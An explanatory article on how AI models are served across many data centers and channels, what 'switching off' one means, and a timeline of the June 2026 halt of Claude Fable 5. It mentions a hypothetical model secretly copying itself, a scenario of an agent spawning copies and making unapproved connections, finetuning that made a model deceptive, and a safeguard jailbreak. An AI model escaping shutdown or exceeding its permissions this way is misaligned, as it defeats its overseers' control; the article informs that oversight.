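# Switching off an AI model that runs in many places at once

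## How does one AI model run in many places at once?

ChatGPT and Claude, the assistants made by the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, each run from very large files of numbers. The companies keep many copies of these files running at once, often in data centers that belong to someone else. People often say that someone could simply switch off an AI system if it became dangerous, but this assumes that the system runs on a single machine, as a chatbot on a laptop does.

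Because a model can run in many places at once, switching it off may take more than one step. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a news report on a bill in the US Congress, describes the proposed switch as several technical processes that a company would disable or throttle, not a physical switch. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives a hypothetical example from when OpenAI's GPT-4 was new. An engineer who discovered that GPT-4 was secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet would have had to turn off ChatGPT, two separate interfaces that other companies' software used to reach the model, and, once it was released, a third interface for customized versions. The model also ran in more than one data center.

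### Weights and serving copies

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months of computation until the model predicts text well. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Engineers call this inference. The machine turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, and produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure, several hundred times for a reply of ordinary length.

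Inference, or running a model, reads the model's weights without changing them. A thousand machines can therefore run the same model, each from its own copy of the weights, without exchanging anything. If one machine fails, no part of the model is lost.

The file is large, but not for a data center. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte, about as much as the drive of a good laptop. A ten-gigabit network link would move it from one data center to another in roughly 13 minutes. Running the model is harder than storing it, because the chips must hold all the weights in their own fast memory to answer at a useful speed. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, the model needs at least six. An operator would more likely use eight, to leave room for the working data of the requests in progress.

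Engineers usually divide each layer's numbers among several chips. Each chip multiplies its own slice, and the chips exchange partial results over fast cables before moving on to the next layer. They repeat this for every token, so they have to be close together, generally in one server or one rack. A single failed chip can stop the whole group. A serving copy is a group like this with one set of weights loaded and answering requests.

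One running copy of a model can work on dozens or hundreds of requests at a time. Operators batch requests because reading the weights from memory takes about as long for fifty requests as for one. As the batch grows, replies eventually slow down, and the operator starts another copy. Operators also put copies on several continents to shorten the distance to users, comply with rules about where data may go, and keep the service up when a data center fails.

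The copies can run on different kinds of chip. Anthropic (2026), announcing a purchase of computing capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom, said that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It says this variety makes the service more resilient for customers, which is reasonable, because a problem with one supplier's machines is less likely to take Claude down everywhere.

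### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chatbot app, the app sends the text to the developer's gateway, a set of servers that check who is asking, whether the account has reached its usage limit, and which model the request is for. Other software sends requests to the same sort of gateway through an API (application programming interface), using a secret key instead of a login.

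A load balancer, software that spreads work across machines, then routes the request. It selects a region, a cluster of data centers in one part of the world, based on distance, spare capacity and any restriction on where the customer's data may travel. Within that region, it selects a serving copy with room for the request. The copy generates the reply token by token, and the gateway passes each token back to Lisbon as it arrives.

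Programs separate from the model that writes the reply may screen the question and the answer for dangerous content. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Claude Fable 5 but without Fable 5's safety classifiers. Two products with different names can therefore use the same set of weights.

If the person in Lisbon asks a follow-up question, it may well go to a different machine from the one that answered the first. A serving copy keeps no lasting memory of the exchange, so each new turn puts a stored record of the conversation through the model again. In a chatbot app, the developer's servers typically fetch this record from a database, while with many APIs the customer's own program resends it every time. A session, in this sense, is one continuing conversation or task whose continuity comes from its record rather than from any one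 machine.

Records can grow long. Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens, the length of several novels, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. Reprocessing the whole record at every turn would waste computation, so operators often keep the intermediate results for a while, and the load balancer tries to send the next turn to a copy that can use them. If that copy is no longer available, another one processes the record from the start, and the user waits a little longer.

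A single request also shows little about what a user is doing. InfoQ reported that Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days because its safety classifiers can detect some kinds of misuse only by analyzing many requests together.

Someone who unplugged the machine generating a particular reply would interrupt a whole batch of replies, perhaps a hundred of them. The users would see an error, press "retry" and continue their conversations on another machine.

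### The channels

A channel is a route by which users reach a model. There are six main ones, and they differ in who operates the hardware.

- The developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or the Claude app. Here the developer runs the serving software, usually on rented machines. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, drew on the company's filing for its stock-market listing and noted that cloud providers own the data centers and GPUs its models run on.
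- The developer's API, which other companies' programs call directly. The hardware arrangement is generally the same as for the app. The traffic is enormous: around the time of its GPT-5.4 model, OpenAI put its APIs at more than 15 billion tokens a minute.
- Cloud resellers. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry all sell access to Claude alongside other models. The cloud company typically owns the machines, but who runs the service on them depends on the route. AWS offers Fable 5 in two ways, through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, and through a "Claude Platform on AWS" that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for.
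- Products with the model built in, such as a writing assistant or a search tool inside office software. The hardware may be the developer's, a cloud company's or the product maker's own, and the person using the product often cannot tell which model is answering, let alone where.
- Installations that customers run, in their own buildings or on capacity they lease. Google, for instance, offers its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model's weights, trains them further and runs the result in a shared data center. The developer's license governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the machines.
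- Downloadable weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the file itself, often on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and whoever downloads it supplies the hardware. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

Several companies can be involved in running one copy of a model, and the company that made the model may not be the one managing it from day to day. For its AI features, Slack, the maker of a workplace messaging service, at one stage ran an outside provider's model in containers (sealed packages of software) on Amazon's cloud, in several regions. The setup kept Slack's data private from the provider and the provider's weights inaccessible to Slack. Slack's engineers still managed the running copies. They balanced requests across them, planned the capacity and wrote the logic for adding more.

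A leading model can launch on most of these channels at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 on its own API, AWS, Microsoft Foundry and other services on June 9, 2026, then took it offline within three days because of a US government directive. A model can also be removed from one channel and stay on others. InfoQ reported that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the menu of its internal Copilot assistant almost immediately because the 30-day storage of prompts conflicted with Microsoft's own rules. Microsoft continued to sell the model to customers.

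Cloud marketplaces that resell Claude brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That share reflects where customers pay rather than whose software answers them, so it is only a rough guide to how much of Claude runs outside Anthropic's direct operation.

### How many requests are running at once

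Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives a rough idea of how much work is under way at any moment. The average number of requests in progress, L, equals the average rate at which they arrive, λ, times the average time each one takes, W:

L = λ × W

Suppose an average of λ requests arrive per second, and each spends an average of W seconds in the system. Over a long period of T seconds, λT requests arrive and spend a total of λTW seconds in the system. Dividing that total by T gives an average of λW requests in progress at a time. This result, known as Little's law, holds whether requests arrive steadily or in bursts, as long as the system keeps up with them.

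For the arrival rate, UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, has about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or roughly 29,000 a second. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the daily figure at the time, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. The time per reply is a guess: say ten seconds. Then

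L ≈ 29,000 per second × 10 seconds ≈ 290,000 requests in progress.

At five seconds per reply, about 145,000 requests would be in progress at once, and at thirty seconds, about 870,000. If a serving copy handles 100 requests at once (another guess), 290,000 requests would keep about 2,900 copies busy, using around 23,000 chips at eight chips per copy. ChatGPT runs on several models, so these copies would not all hold the same weights. The estimate is an average over the day. BGR reports that only about 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily prompts came from the United States, so users in other time zones will have flattened the peaks without removing them.

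The number is surely higher now. UNU's count dates from when ChatGPT had a little over 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion. If each user still sends as many messages as before, that makes about 4.3 billion messages a day and, at ten seconds each, half a million requests in progress at once. Each user may also be sending more messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, but many new, lighter users could lower the average.

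Long requests add much more to L than short ones. Fable 5 can produce up to 128,000 tokens in answer to one request, which would take about 21 minutes at an assumed 100 tokens a second. By Little's law, one such request adds as much to L as 128 ordinary ten-second requests.

### Why serving takes less hardware than training

Serving all of a model's users takes a lot of hardware, in this case twenty-three thousand chips. Serving is still the easy part, because one working copy needs only a small amount of hardware, and where the model could run depends on that smaller amount.

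A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference takes two per weight for each token processed. By this estimate, training a model of any size on 20 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as using it to generate 60 trillion tokens, or 60 billion replies of 1,000 tokens each, not counting the arithmetic for reading the prompts. At their mid-2025 rate of use, ChatGPT's users would receive that many replies in 24 days, while an office with a few hundred staff would need many centuries.

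To finish training within months, the developer must do all that arithmetic on tens of thousands of chips at once. The chips share a single computation and constantly exchange results, which favors putting them in one enormous site or a few closely linked ones. Training also needs several times as much memory per weight as serving does, because the chips must track how each weight is changing. Copies that serve users run independently of one another. The eight chips from the earlier example fit in one server that draws more than ten kilowatts, and an ordinary commercial data center can house it without anyone outside noticing.

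Company accounts give only a rough idea of the difference between training a model and running one copy of it. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about four times as much. But the first sum covers every serving copy, and the second covers many experiments as well as the final training runs. One training run costs far more than four times as much as running one serving copy.

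Colgan and colleagues, who study whether the US government could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, conclude that more sites could run a given model than could have produced it, and that the sites that could run it are smaller and harder to see. A training site for a leading model has its own substations and cooling plant and shows up in planning records and satellite photographs, unlike a rack in a rented hall.

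The supply of chips still limits how many copies of a model can run. When Slack was running its provider's model, the high-end Nvidia chips it wanted were often unavailable, and new copies started too slowly for the company to add capacity instantly. This limit matters much less for smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which an individual can rent by the hour.

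## What exactly is switched off?

An order to "switch off the model" could refer to one reply, to the file of weights, or to any of several things in between. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article from September 2026, quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI on the contrast with a factory, where one big switch shuts off every machine. A model that runs in many data centers has no such switch, so the effect depends on what someone turns off. From smallest to largest, the candidates are roughly these:

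| Unit | What stops | What remains | Can it restart? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | The rest of that answer | The conversation and all other replies | Yes, if the user asks again, though the wording will probably differ | The user or the operator |
| One session | One conversation or task | Every serving copy and every other session | Yes, if anyone still has the record | The user, or whoever stores the record |
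| One agent's task | The software loop that keeps calling the model | The model, and anything the agent has already set going elsewhere | Usually, from the agent's saved files and logs | Whoever runs the agent's software |
| One serving copy | All the replies in its current batch | The session records and the other copies | Yes, once the chips have loaded the weights again | Whoever operates the chips |
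| One region | All serving copies in one cluster of data centers | Copies in other regions, which take over as much traffic as they have room for | Yes | The cloud company or the developer's engineers |
| One channel | Access by one route, such as the app | The same model on other channels | Yes | The company that runs the channel |
| One model version | Inference from one set of weights, wherever the developer and its partners control it | Other versions, the stored weights, and copies outside that control | Yes, while someone has the weights | The developer, with help from resellers and product makers |
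| All versions of a model | Inference from every set of weights in the family, within the same limits | The stored weights, outside copies, and other developers' models | Yes, while someone has the weights | The developer, again with help |
| The stored weights | Nothing at first | Copies already running, backups, and files that other people hold | Only from a surviving file. Otherwise the developer has to train a new model | Whoever holds each file |

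One serving copy handles parts of many sessions, and a long session may pass through many serving copies. An engineer can therefore switch off a whole serving copy while a session it was handling continues on another.

Deleting the stored weights has little immediate effect because the chips read the weights from their own memory. A copy that has already loaded them keeps answering requests until it crashes or someone restarts it.

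A model's name can also mislead someone who wants to stop it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights, so stopping everything called Fable 5 would leave those weights running as Mythos 5. One name can also cover several models. According to the 2025 blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, some versions of GPT-5 sent each message to one of several internal models, depending on the prompt.

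### Sixty-four conversations on one group of chips

Suppose that eight chips hold one serving copy and are answering 64 conversations when an engineer cuts their power.

Until that moment the chips were working on all 64 replies as one batch. Each layer of the model contains large tables of weights. Call one of them W. For each conversation, the chips have a column of numbers that represents the token they are working on. They put the 64 columns side by side and multiply them all by W in one operation:

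W × [x₁ x₂ … x₆₄] = [Wx₁ Wx₂ … Wx₆₄]

Each column of the result depends on W and on one conversation's column. The conversations share the chips and the weights, but no content passes from one to another.

Each conversation also needs its own memory, because the next token depends on the earlier ones. The part of the model that handles this is called attention, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how it works. For every token, each attention layer computes a "key", which indexes the kind of information the token carries, and a "value", which encodes that information. For each later token, the layer computes a "query", compares it with all the earlier keys, and mixes in the values whose keys match best. The chips keep the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. This store is called the attention cache, or KV cache.

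The cache is much bigger than the text. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that is small by current standards, has 80 layers. For each token, every layer stores eight keys and eight values, each made up of 128 numbers. That makes 80 × 8 × 2 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token, or about 330 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A conversation of 10,000 tokens would need a cache of about 3.3 gigabytes, roughly 80,000 times the size of the text, which would take up around 40 kilobytes.

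When the power goes off, the chips lose their copy of the weights and all 64 caches, and 64 replies break off, many mid-sentence. The file of weights and the 64 records are stored elsewhere, so each conversation can resume on another serving copy, perhaps a different one for each, once that copy has built a new cache from the record. Beckmann and Butlin report that operators generally rebuild the cache even when they could save it, because storing and moving caches costs too much. Rebuilding is fairly quick because the new copy already has all the text and can process the tokens in parallel instead of one after another. The new copy may word the rest of the answer differently, since models normally choose each token with some randomness.

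The rebuilt cache can contain what amounts to a plan. Beckmann and Butlin recount an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" had appeared inside the model before it wrote the first word of the new line, and this pattern influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If the chips had failed after "His hunger", another copy of the same model would have rebuilt almost the same internal state, including the pattern for "rabbit". A different model would have had to work from the text alone and might have chosen another rhyme, such as "habit".

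This matters if the unfinished reply was harmful. Cutting the power interrupts the reply, but a copy that continues from the record is likely to go in the same direction.

Deleting a session ends one conversation but leaves the serving copy running. If the operator deletes the record and the cache of one of the 64 conversations, the chips carry on with the other 63. The only change to the serving copy is a few gigabytes of free memory, which the next user's conversation will soon fill. A user who saved the text of the deleted conversation can still paste it into a new chat and continue from about the same place.

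### Pausing, withdrawing access and deleting

People also use "switch off" for three different actions.

- Pausing stops the computation and keeps whatever is necessary to continue later. An operator who shuts down the chips but keeps the weights and the session records has paused the model.
- Withdrawing access closes the route between some users and the model. The model may go on running for everyone else, including the developer's own staff.
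- Deleting destroys a file. It is permanent only if nobody has another copy.

A company can pause one agent, withdraw access from one account or delete one conversation. It can also pause, withdraw or delete an entire model.

The blog post *Just switch it off* takes switching off an AI to mean deleting its weights so that nobody can deploy it. In an emergency, that would be a poor first step. The running copies would continue for a while, and the developer would have to track down every backup. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, because investigators need the weights to reproduce the behavior. Stopping the chips that run the model is faster and lets the developer decide later whether to delete the weights. Developers may have other reasons to keep a withdrawn model's weights.

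Withdrawing public access to a model is enough when the danger comes from what users do with it, such as asking for help with a cyberattack. If the danger comes from the model's own actions, engineers would also have to pause the developer's internal agents that run on the same weights, and there may be hundreds of them.

A developer can also restrict a model without shutting it down. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is a collection of measures that can stop a system, isolate it or safely degrade it. Isolating a model might mean cutting its network connection while it keeps running, and degrading it might mean taking away its tools or limiting how many requests it handles.

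### What counts as one AI?

Philosophers have asked what single thing, if any, a person is talking to when using a chatbot. Many of them want to know whether AI systems have minds, and which entities would deserve protection if they did. Their answers matter for shutdown even if language models have no minds, because each answer identifies a unit and implies something about when that unit is off.

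Asking the model what is switched off does not help much. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reprints a conversation in which Claude described itself and a parallel copy as "two separate but equally valid expressions of Claudeness". The paper finds merit in this imagery but does not treat it as a report of any inner life.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people are talking to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He rejects the model itself as the conversation partner because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the individual machine, because it handles many conversations at once, and perhaps only one turn of each. He considers the "virtual instance" a better candidate. This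 is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. But a service can replace the model halfway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each one takes over the conversational history of the one before.

A thread is off when nothing continues from its history any more. If all 64 conversations resume elsewhere, the power cut ends none of them. Even retiring the entire model might not end them if a newer model continues from their records. This account would be of little help to someone trying to stop a dangerous model, but Chalmers's aim was to identify conversation partners. A thread can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it, as when a user never reopens a chat and its record sits unused in a database.

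*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* questions whether threads hold together as well as Chalmers supposes. An engineer could in principle alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and the post's author expects the text would still make sense. The author would therefore shrink the unit to a single token, together with the text before it and the weights that produced the token. A unit that small doesn't last long enough for anyone to switch it off. In another of the post's examples, a user tells a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread continues and no computer has stopped, but the partner the user had been talking to is gone.

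Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, largely because of the attention cache. A different model cannot use the old cache and must build its own, so many of the internal states that had been guiding the conversation are lost. They conclude that a conversation that changes models probably hosts one mind after another, if it hosts any. On this view, retiring a model ends every virtual instance of it, even if all the conversations continue with a successor. They consider two interpretations of a conversation that moves to another machine with the same weights. Either each machine hosts a new instance that reconstructs its predecessor's history, or there is a single instance whose internal state is interrupted and then rebuilt. The power cut would end 64 instances on the first interpretation but only interrupt them on the second.

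Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that no single partner lasts through the conversation. He calls the impression of one the "persisting interlocutor illusion", and compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, each with complete notes. Beckmann and Butlin report that Birch accepts only two plausible candidates for consciousness: a single pass of the computation through the model, and the physical system that runs it. A single pass normally ends by itself in a fraction of a second, but someone can switch off the physical system by cutting its power. On Birch's view, then, pulling the plug could switch off a candidate for consciousness, even though there is no lasting conversation partner to switch off.

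Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache connects the steps of a conversation far more richly than a transcript could. By their count, when Llama 3 70B predicts the next word after 100 earlier tokens, it draws on 64,000 separate links to those tokens. This is a good reply for an answer that one group of chips writes from start to finish, but it is weaker for the 64 interrupted conversations. Their caches no longer exist, so the new machines have only the text and an identical set of weights to work from. They are like the new doctor in Birch's example, who works from the old notes, except that this doctor would also have exactly the same brain as the old one. That is a large difference, and philosophers disagree about how much it should count.

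The main puzzle in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller 2025) is how to count minds that share chips. Suppose the computation behind one conversation would be conscious if it ran alone. Derek Shiller asks what happens when a cluster interweaves it with the computations for many others. One answer is that the cluster can host many minds at once, and another is that it can host one at most. Shiller finds both coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. Switching off the group of chips in the example might therefore stop 64 minds, one mind or none. Deleting a single session might end a mind, or only take away one of the things a larger mind was doing.

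In a related article, Shiller describes a much closer tie between hardware and a computation. Some chips only compute SHA-256, a standard function for making digital fingerprints of data. Their circuits have fixed jobs and belong mainly to one system, and Shiller says such a circuit "enbrains" the algorithm. Unplugging one of these chips stops that system and nothing else. The eight chips in the example are general-purpose, and 64 conversations share them, so no conversation has its own hardware to unplug.

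Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The Pando Problem* that plants may be a better guide than people to what counts as an individual AI. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the rest standing, so each tree is in a sense an individual, but the whole grove is also one organism. Kulveit thinks that a conversation, a model and a family of models could similarly each count as an individual, depending on what someone wants to know.

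Ending a conversation is like cutting down one trunk in Pando, the aspen grove whose trunks share a root system. The comparison fits the roots less well, because the copies serving users have no common root that someone could kill. Each group of chips has its own full set of weights, so the copies are more like cuttings from Pando planted in different countries, a case Kulveit also raises. Someone would have to delete each set separately. Kulveit adds that developers could probably recreate an AI's character fairly well by training a different model on enough examples of it. If the character is the individual, deleting every copy of the original weights might not end that individual.

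Beckmann and Butlin propose two further views on which the individual depends partly on the persona that a model adopts. They define a persona as a stable, recurring set of traits and values that an observer can recognize. Their evidence includes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of the evaluation questions, most of which had nothing to do with programming. Versions trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers have since found a direction in such models' internal activity that corresponds to an "evil" persona. Increasing activity in that direction brings out the behavior, and reducing it suppresses the behavior.

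If the persona is what counts, engineers could in principle switch it off in every serving copy without stopping any chips. They would have to keep applying the correction, however, because the ability underlying the persona's behavior would remain in the weights. Beckmann and Butlin argue that this ability must have been there before the training on insecure code, which could not have created all of the behavior from nothing.

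### Why the choice of unit matters

For an engineer, what to stop depends on where the unwanted behavior comes from. If a user has talked a model into playing a harmful role, the cause is in the text of that session. Deleting the session would end the role, but shutting down the chips would not, because another machine would continue from the same text. A faulty chip affects one serving copy, and badly written instructions that a company adds to every request affect one product. If the cause is in the weights, as with the model trained on insecure code, every copy on every channel has the same problem.

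Suppose a fault in the weights affects one reply in 10,000. If one model is answering all of the 290,000 requests estimated earlier to be in progress, about 29 replies would be going wrong at any moment, and stopping the one that somebody noticed would leave about 28 still running.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard it could be to find the right unit to switch off. In its story, set in 2030, the Claude app offers to speed up a user's slow home internet, and the user taps "Yes". The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. An agent that identified itself as a version of Claude approved one of the connections, but nobody can tell which agent it was, and some of the others no longer exist.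 The paper is about legal liability, and it notes that a penalty will not deter an AI if a different AI bears it. A shutdown can miss its target in the same way. Even if the owner found and stopped the responsible copy, the other copies would have the same weights and could make the same mistake, and the connection might stay open.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. That is plausible when an agent has gone wrong on one company's machines. But if the fault is in the model's weights, disconnecting those machines doesn't affect copies running elsewhere with the same fault.

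Engineers can narrow down the cause by sending the saved record to another copy of the model, with no tools or network access. If the behavior returns, a faulty chip is probably not the cause. They can then try similar requests in fresh conversations, and if the behavior still returns, they have reason to suspect the weights. Rare faults take longer to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault at least once, engineers would need about 30,000 replies. One serving copy that handles 100 requests at a time, at ten seconds each, would take 50 minutes to generate them, and someone would still have to check them. Unless the developer had already halted the model everywhere, its other copies would keep answering users during the tests.

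## How can a developer stop a model everywhere it is served?

A halt stops all inference with one model on every channel where somebody can stop it. The developer can do much of this with one command, but companies that serve the model from their own machines have to do the rest. Anthropic carried out a halt on the evening of June 12, 2026, after the US government ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

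### The steps of a halt

An engineer first disables the model's name at the gateway, where every request arrives with the name of a model. This stops new requests through both the app and the API. It takes one command, but a gateway consists of many servers, and each may need seconds or minutes to pick up the change. The engineer also has to disable every name the model goes by. On Amazon's Bedrock, Fable 5 had one name for requests that could go to any of three American regions and another for requests that could go anywhere in the world, according to *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a test by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude.

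The gateway should also avoid reporting its refusals as temporary faults, such as an overloaded server, because programs often respond to those by trying again. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* (tokenmixai, 2026) gives the example of a program that tries five times, and warns developers not to use this pattern on a suspended model. If the gateway signaled a temporary fault, such programs could send it five times as many requests as before the halt. A better choice is error 410, the standard web code for something that is gone. LLM Gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to several suppliers, returned this error after withdrawing Fable 5 over what it called a usage-policy matter with Anthropic (*Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*).

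Refusing the name also ends most open sessions, because each new turn of a conversation is a new request. The exceptions are replies that the gateway has already let through. Engineers can allow these to finish or cut the connections. An ordinary reply is over in seconds, but Fable 5's longest possible reply would take about 21 minutes. Someone who thought the model was dangerous would not want to wait that long. (An agent in the middle of a task may also leave things half done on other companies' systems.)

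Next, any cloud reseller that runs the gateway has to revoke access in every region. AWS offered two routes to Fable 5. Anthropic operated one, the Claude Platform on AWS, and could presumably close it without Amazon's help, but Amazon had to close the other, Bedrock. Yun (2026), the launch announcement on Amazon's cloud blog, listed two Bedrock regions for Fable 5, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, while the Claude Platform on AWS covered four continents. Google and Microsoft also sold the model, so Anthropic needed them to act as well.

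Closing only some channels can shift traffic to the others. LLM Gateway reached Fable 5 through both Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, and it had to disable both routes. Such services often switch suppliers automatically when one fails. If Anthropic had closed its own API and left Bedrock open, some requests would have gone to Bedrock instead.

A model is easier to stop in products that have it built in. If a product calls the developer's API, its requests fail as soon as the gateway rejects the model's name, even if the product's maker does nothing. The maker still has to remove the model from its menus and tell its customers. GitHub had offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant in ten places, including several code editors, its website and its phone apps. On June 12 it suspended the model in all of them and left the other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026).

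The developer's own staff may use the model without going through the public gateway. Researchers run experiments on separate clusters, and internal agents may call the same weights under a test name. Only the developer has to act, but it may have to issue many commands, and it needs an up-to-date list of where its weights are running.

At this point the chips still hold the weights, and the model could answer again within seconds if someone reopened the gateway. To unload the serving copies, engineers set the software that manages the cluster to run none of them, which frees the chips' memory for another model. The developer can do this on the machines it controls, and the cloud company has to do it on the others. Unloading can wait if the worry is customer misuse, but if the model itself is misbehaving, engineers should stop its chips or cut their network connections first.

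Finally, someone has to send test requests under every model name, on every channel and in every region to check that nothing still answers. Outsiders can do some of this testing. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* reported the results of automatic tests, run every five minutes, of Anthropic's API and of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Tests at that interval can time a cut-off only to within five minutes, and a failed request doesn't show whether the chips have stopped running the model or the gateway is just refusing requests. An answer doesn't prove that Fable 5 is still running either, because from the start its safeguards handed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, since Fable 5 replied only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, when Classmethod asked for its model name. The developer therefore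 needs to check the clusters' logs for any computation with the model's weights, and on Bedrock it depends on Amazon's logs.

### The evening of June 12, 2026

Soon after Fable 5's release on June 9, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary.

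Many accounts of what followed mention a 90-minute deadline. This comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), in which a source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1pm on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reported the deadline, citing a source familiar with Anthropic. The figure therefore comes from Anthropic's side, though officials agree that they asked the company to act before they issued any order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

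The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30pm with both models still running. The written order arrived almost three hours later and took effect immediately.

The timeline below uses US Eastern time, which is four hours behind the UTC times on the status pages. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. The times of the two companies' notices come from monitoring services that copy status pages. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) has Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has Amazon's. The best evidence of the actual cut-off is the end of a log that the programmer Simon Willison published in a blog post, also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The log came from a script Willison wrote that sent the word "hi" to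 Fable 5 through the API about once a minute.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | After the written order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00pm | The government tells Anthropic by phone to take down both models within 90 minutes | 4 h 21 min before | Axios |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the written order | 0 | Anthropic |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min | Pulsetic |
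| 9:01pm | Fable 5 still works in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 3 h 40 min | Willison |
| 9:26pm | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min | Pingoru |
| 9:57pm | The API answers Willison's test for the last time | 4 h 36 min | Willison |
| 9:59pm | The API refuses the test for the first time | 4 h 38 min | Willison |

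Anthropic's notice was headed "We've suspended access", but the API kept answering Willison for another 67 minutes. Anyone who needs to know whether a model is off should test it as well as read the status page.

Willison's last successful request and first failed one were 61 seconds apart, as you would expect from a single change at the gateway. But the script tested only one account on one channel, so other users may have lost access somewhat earlier or later. Axios and Fortune both reported that service ended at about 10pm, which agrees with the log.

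The engineering work probably took much less than 4 hours and 38 minutes. Axios's source said Amodei and other Anthropic officials were still talking to the administration after they learned it would impose the export rules. Anthropic also had to work out what the order required and bring in its partners. A company that had already decided to halt a model and agreed the procedure with its cloud providers could presumably have closed the same channels in well under an hour. The shutdown could also have taken longer if one of the partners had had no one available on a Friday night.

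The time the last channel closed is less clear. Amazon's notice gives the time it announced Anthropic's request, but Bedrock may have stopped serving the models before or after that. Netlify, a web-hosting company with its own gateway to AI models, did not report failing Fable 5 requests until 4:25am on June 13, nearly six and a half hours after Willison's test failed, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). On June 15, Netlify marked the incident as resolved, though Fable 5 did not return for another 16 days.

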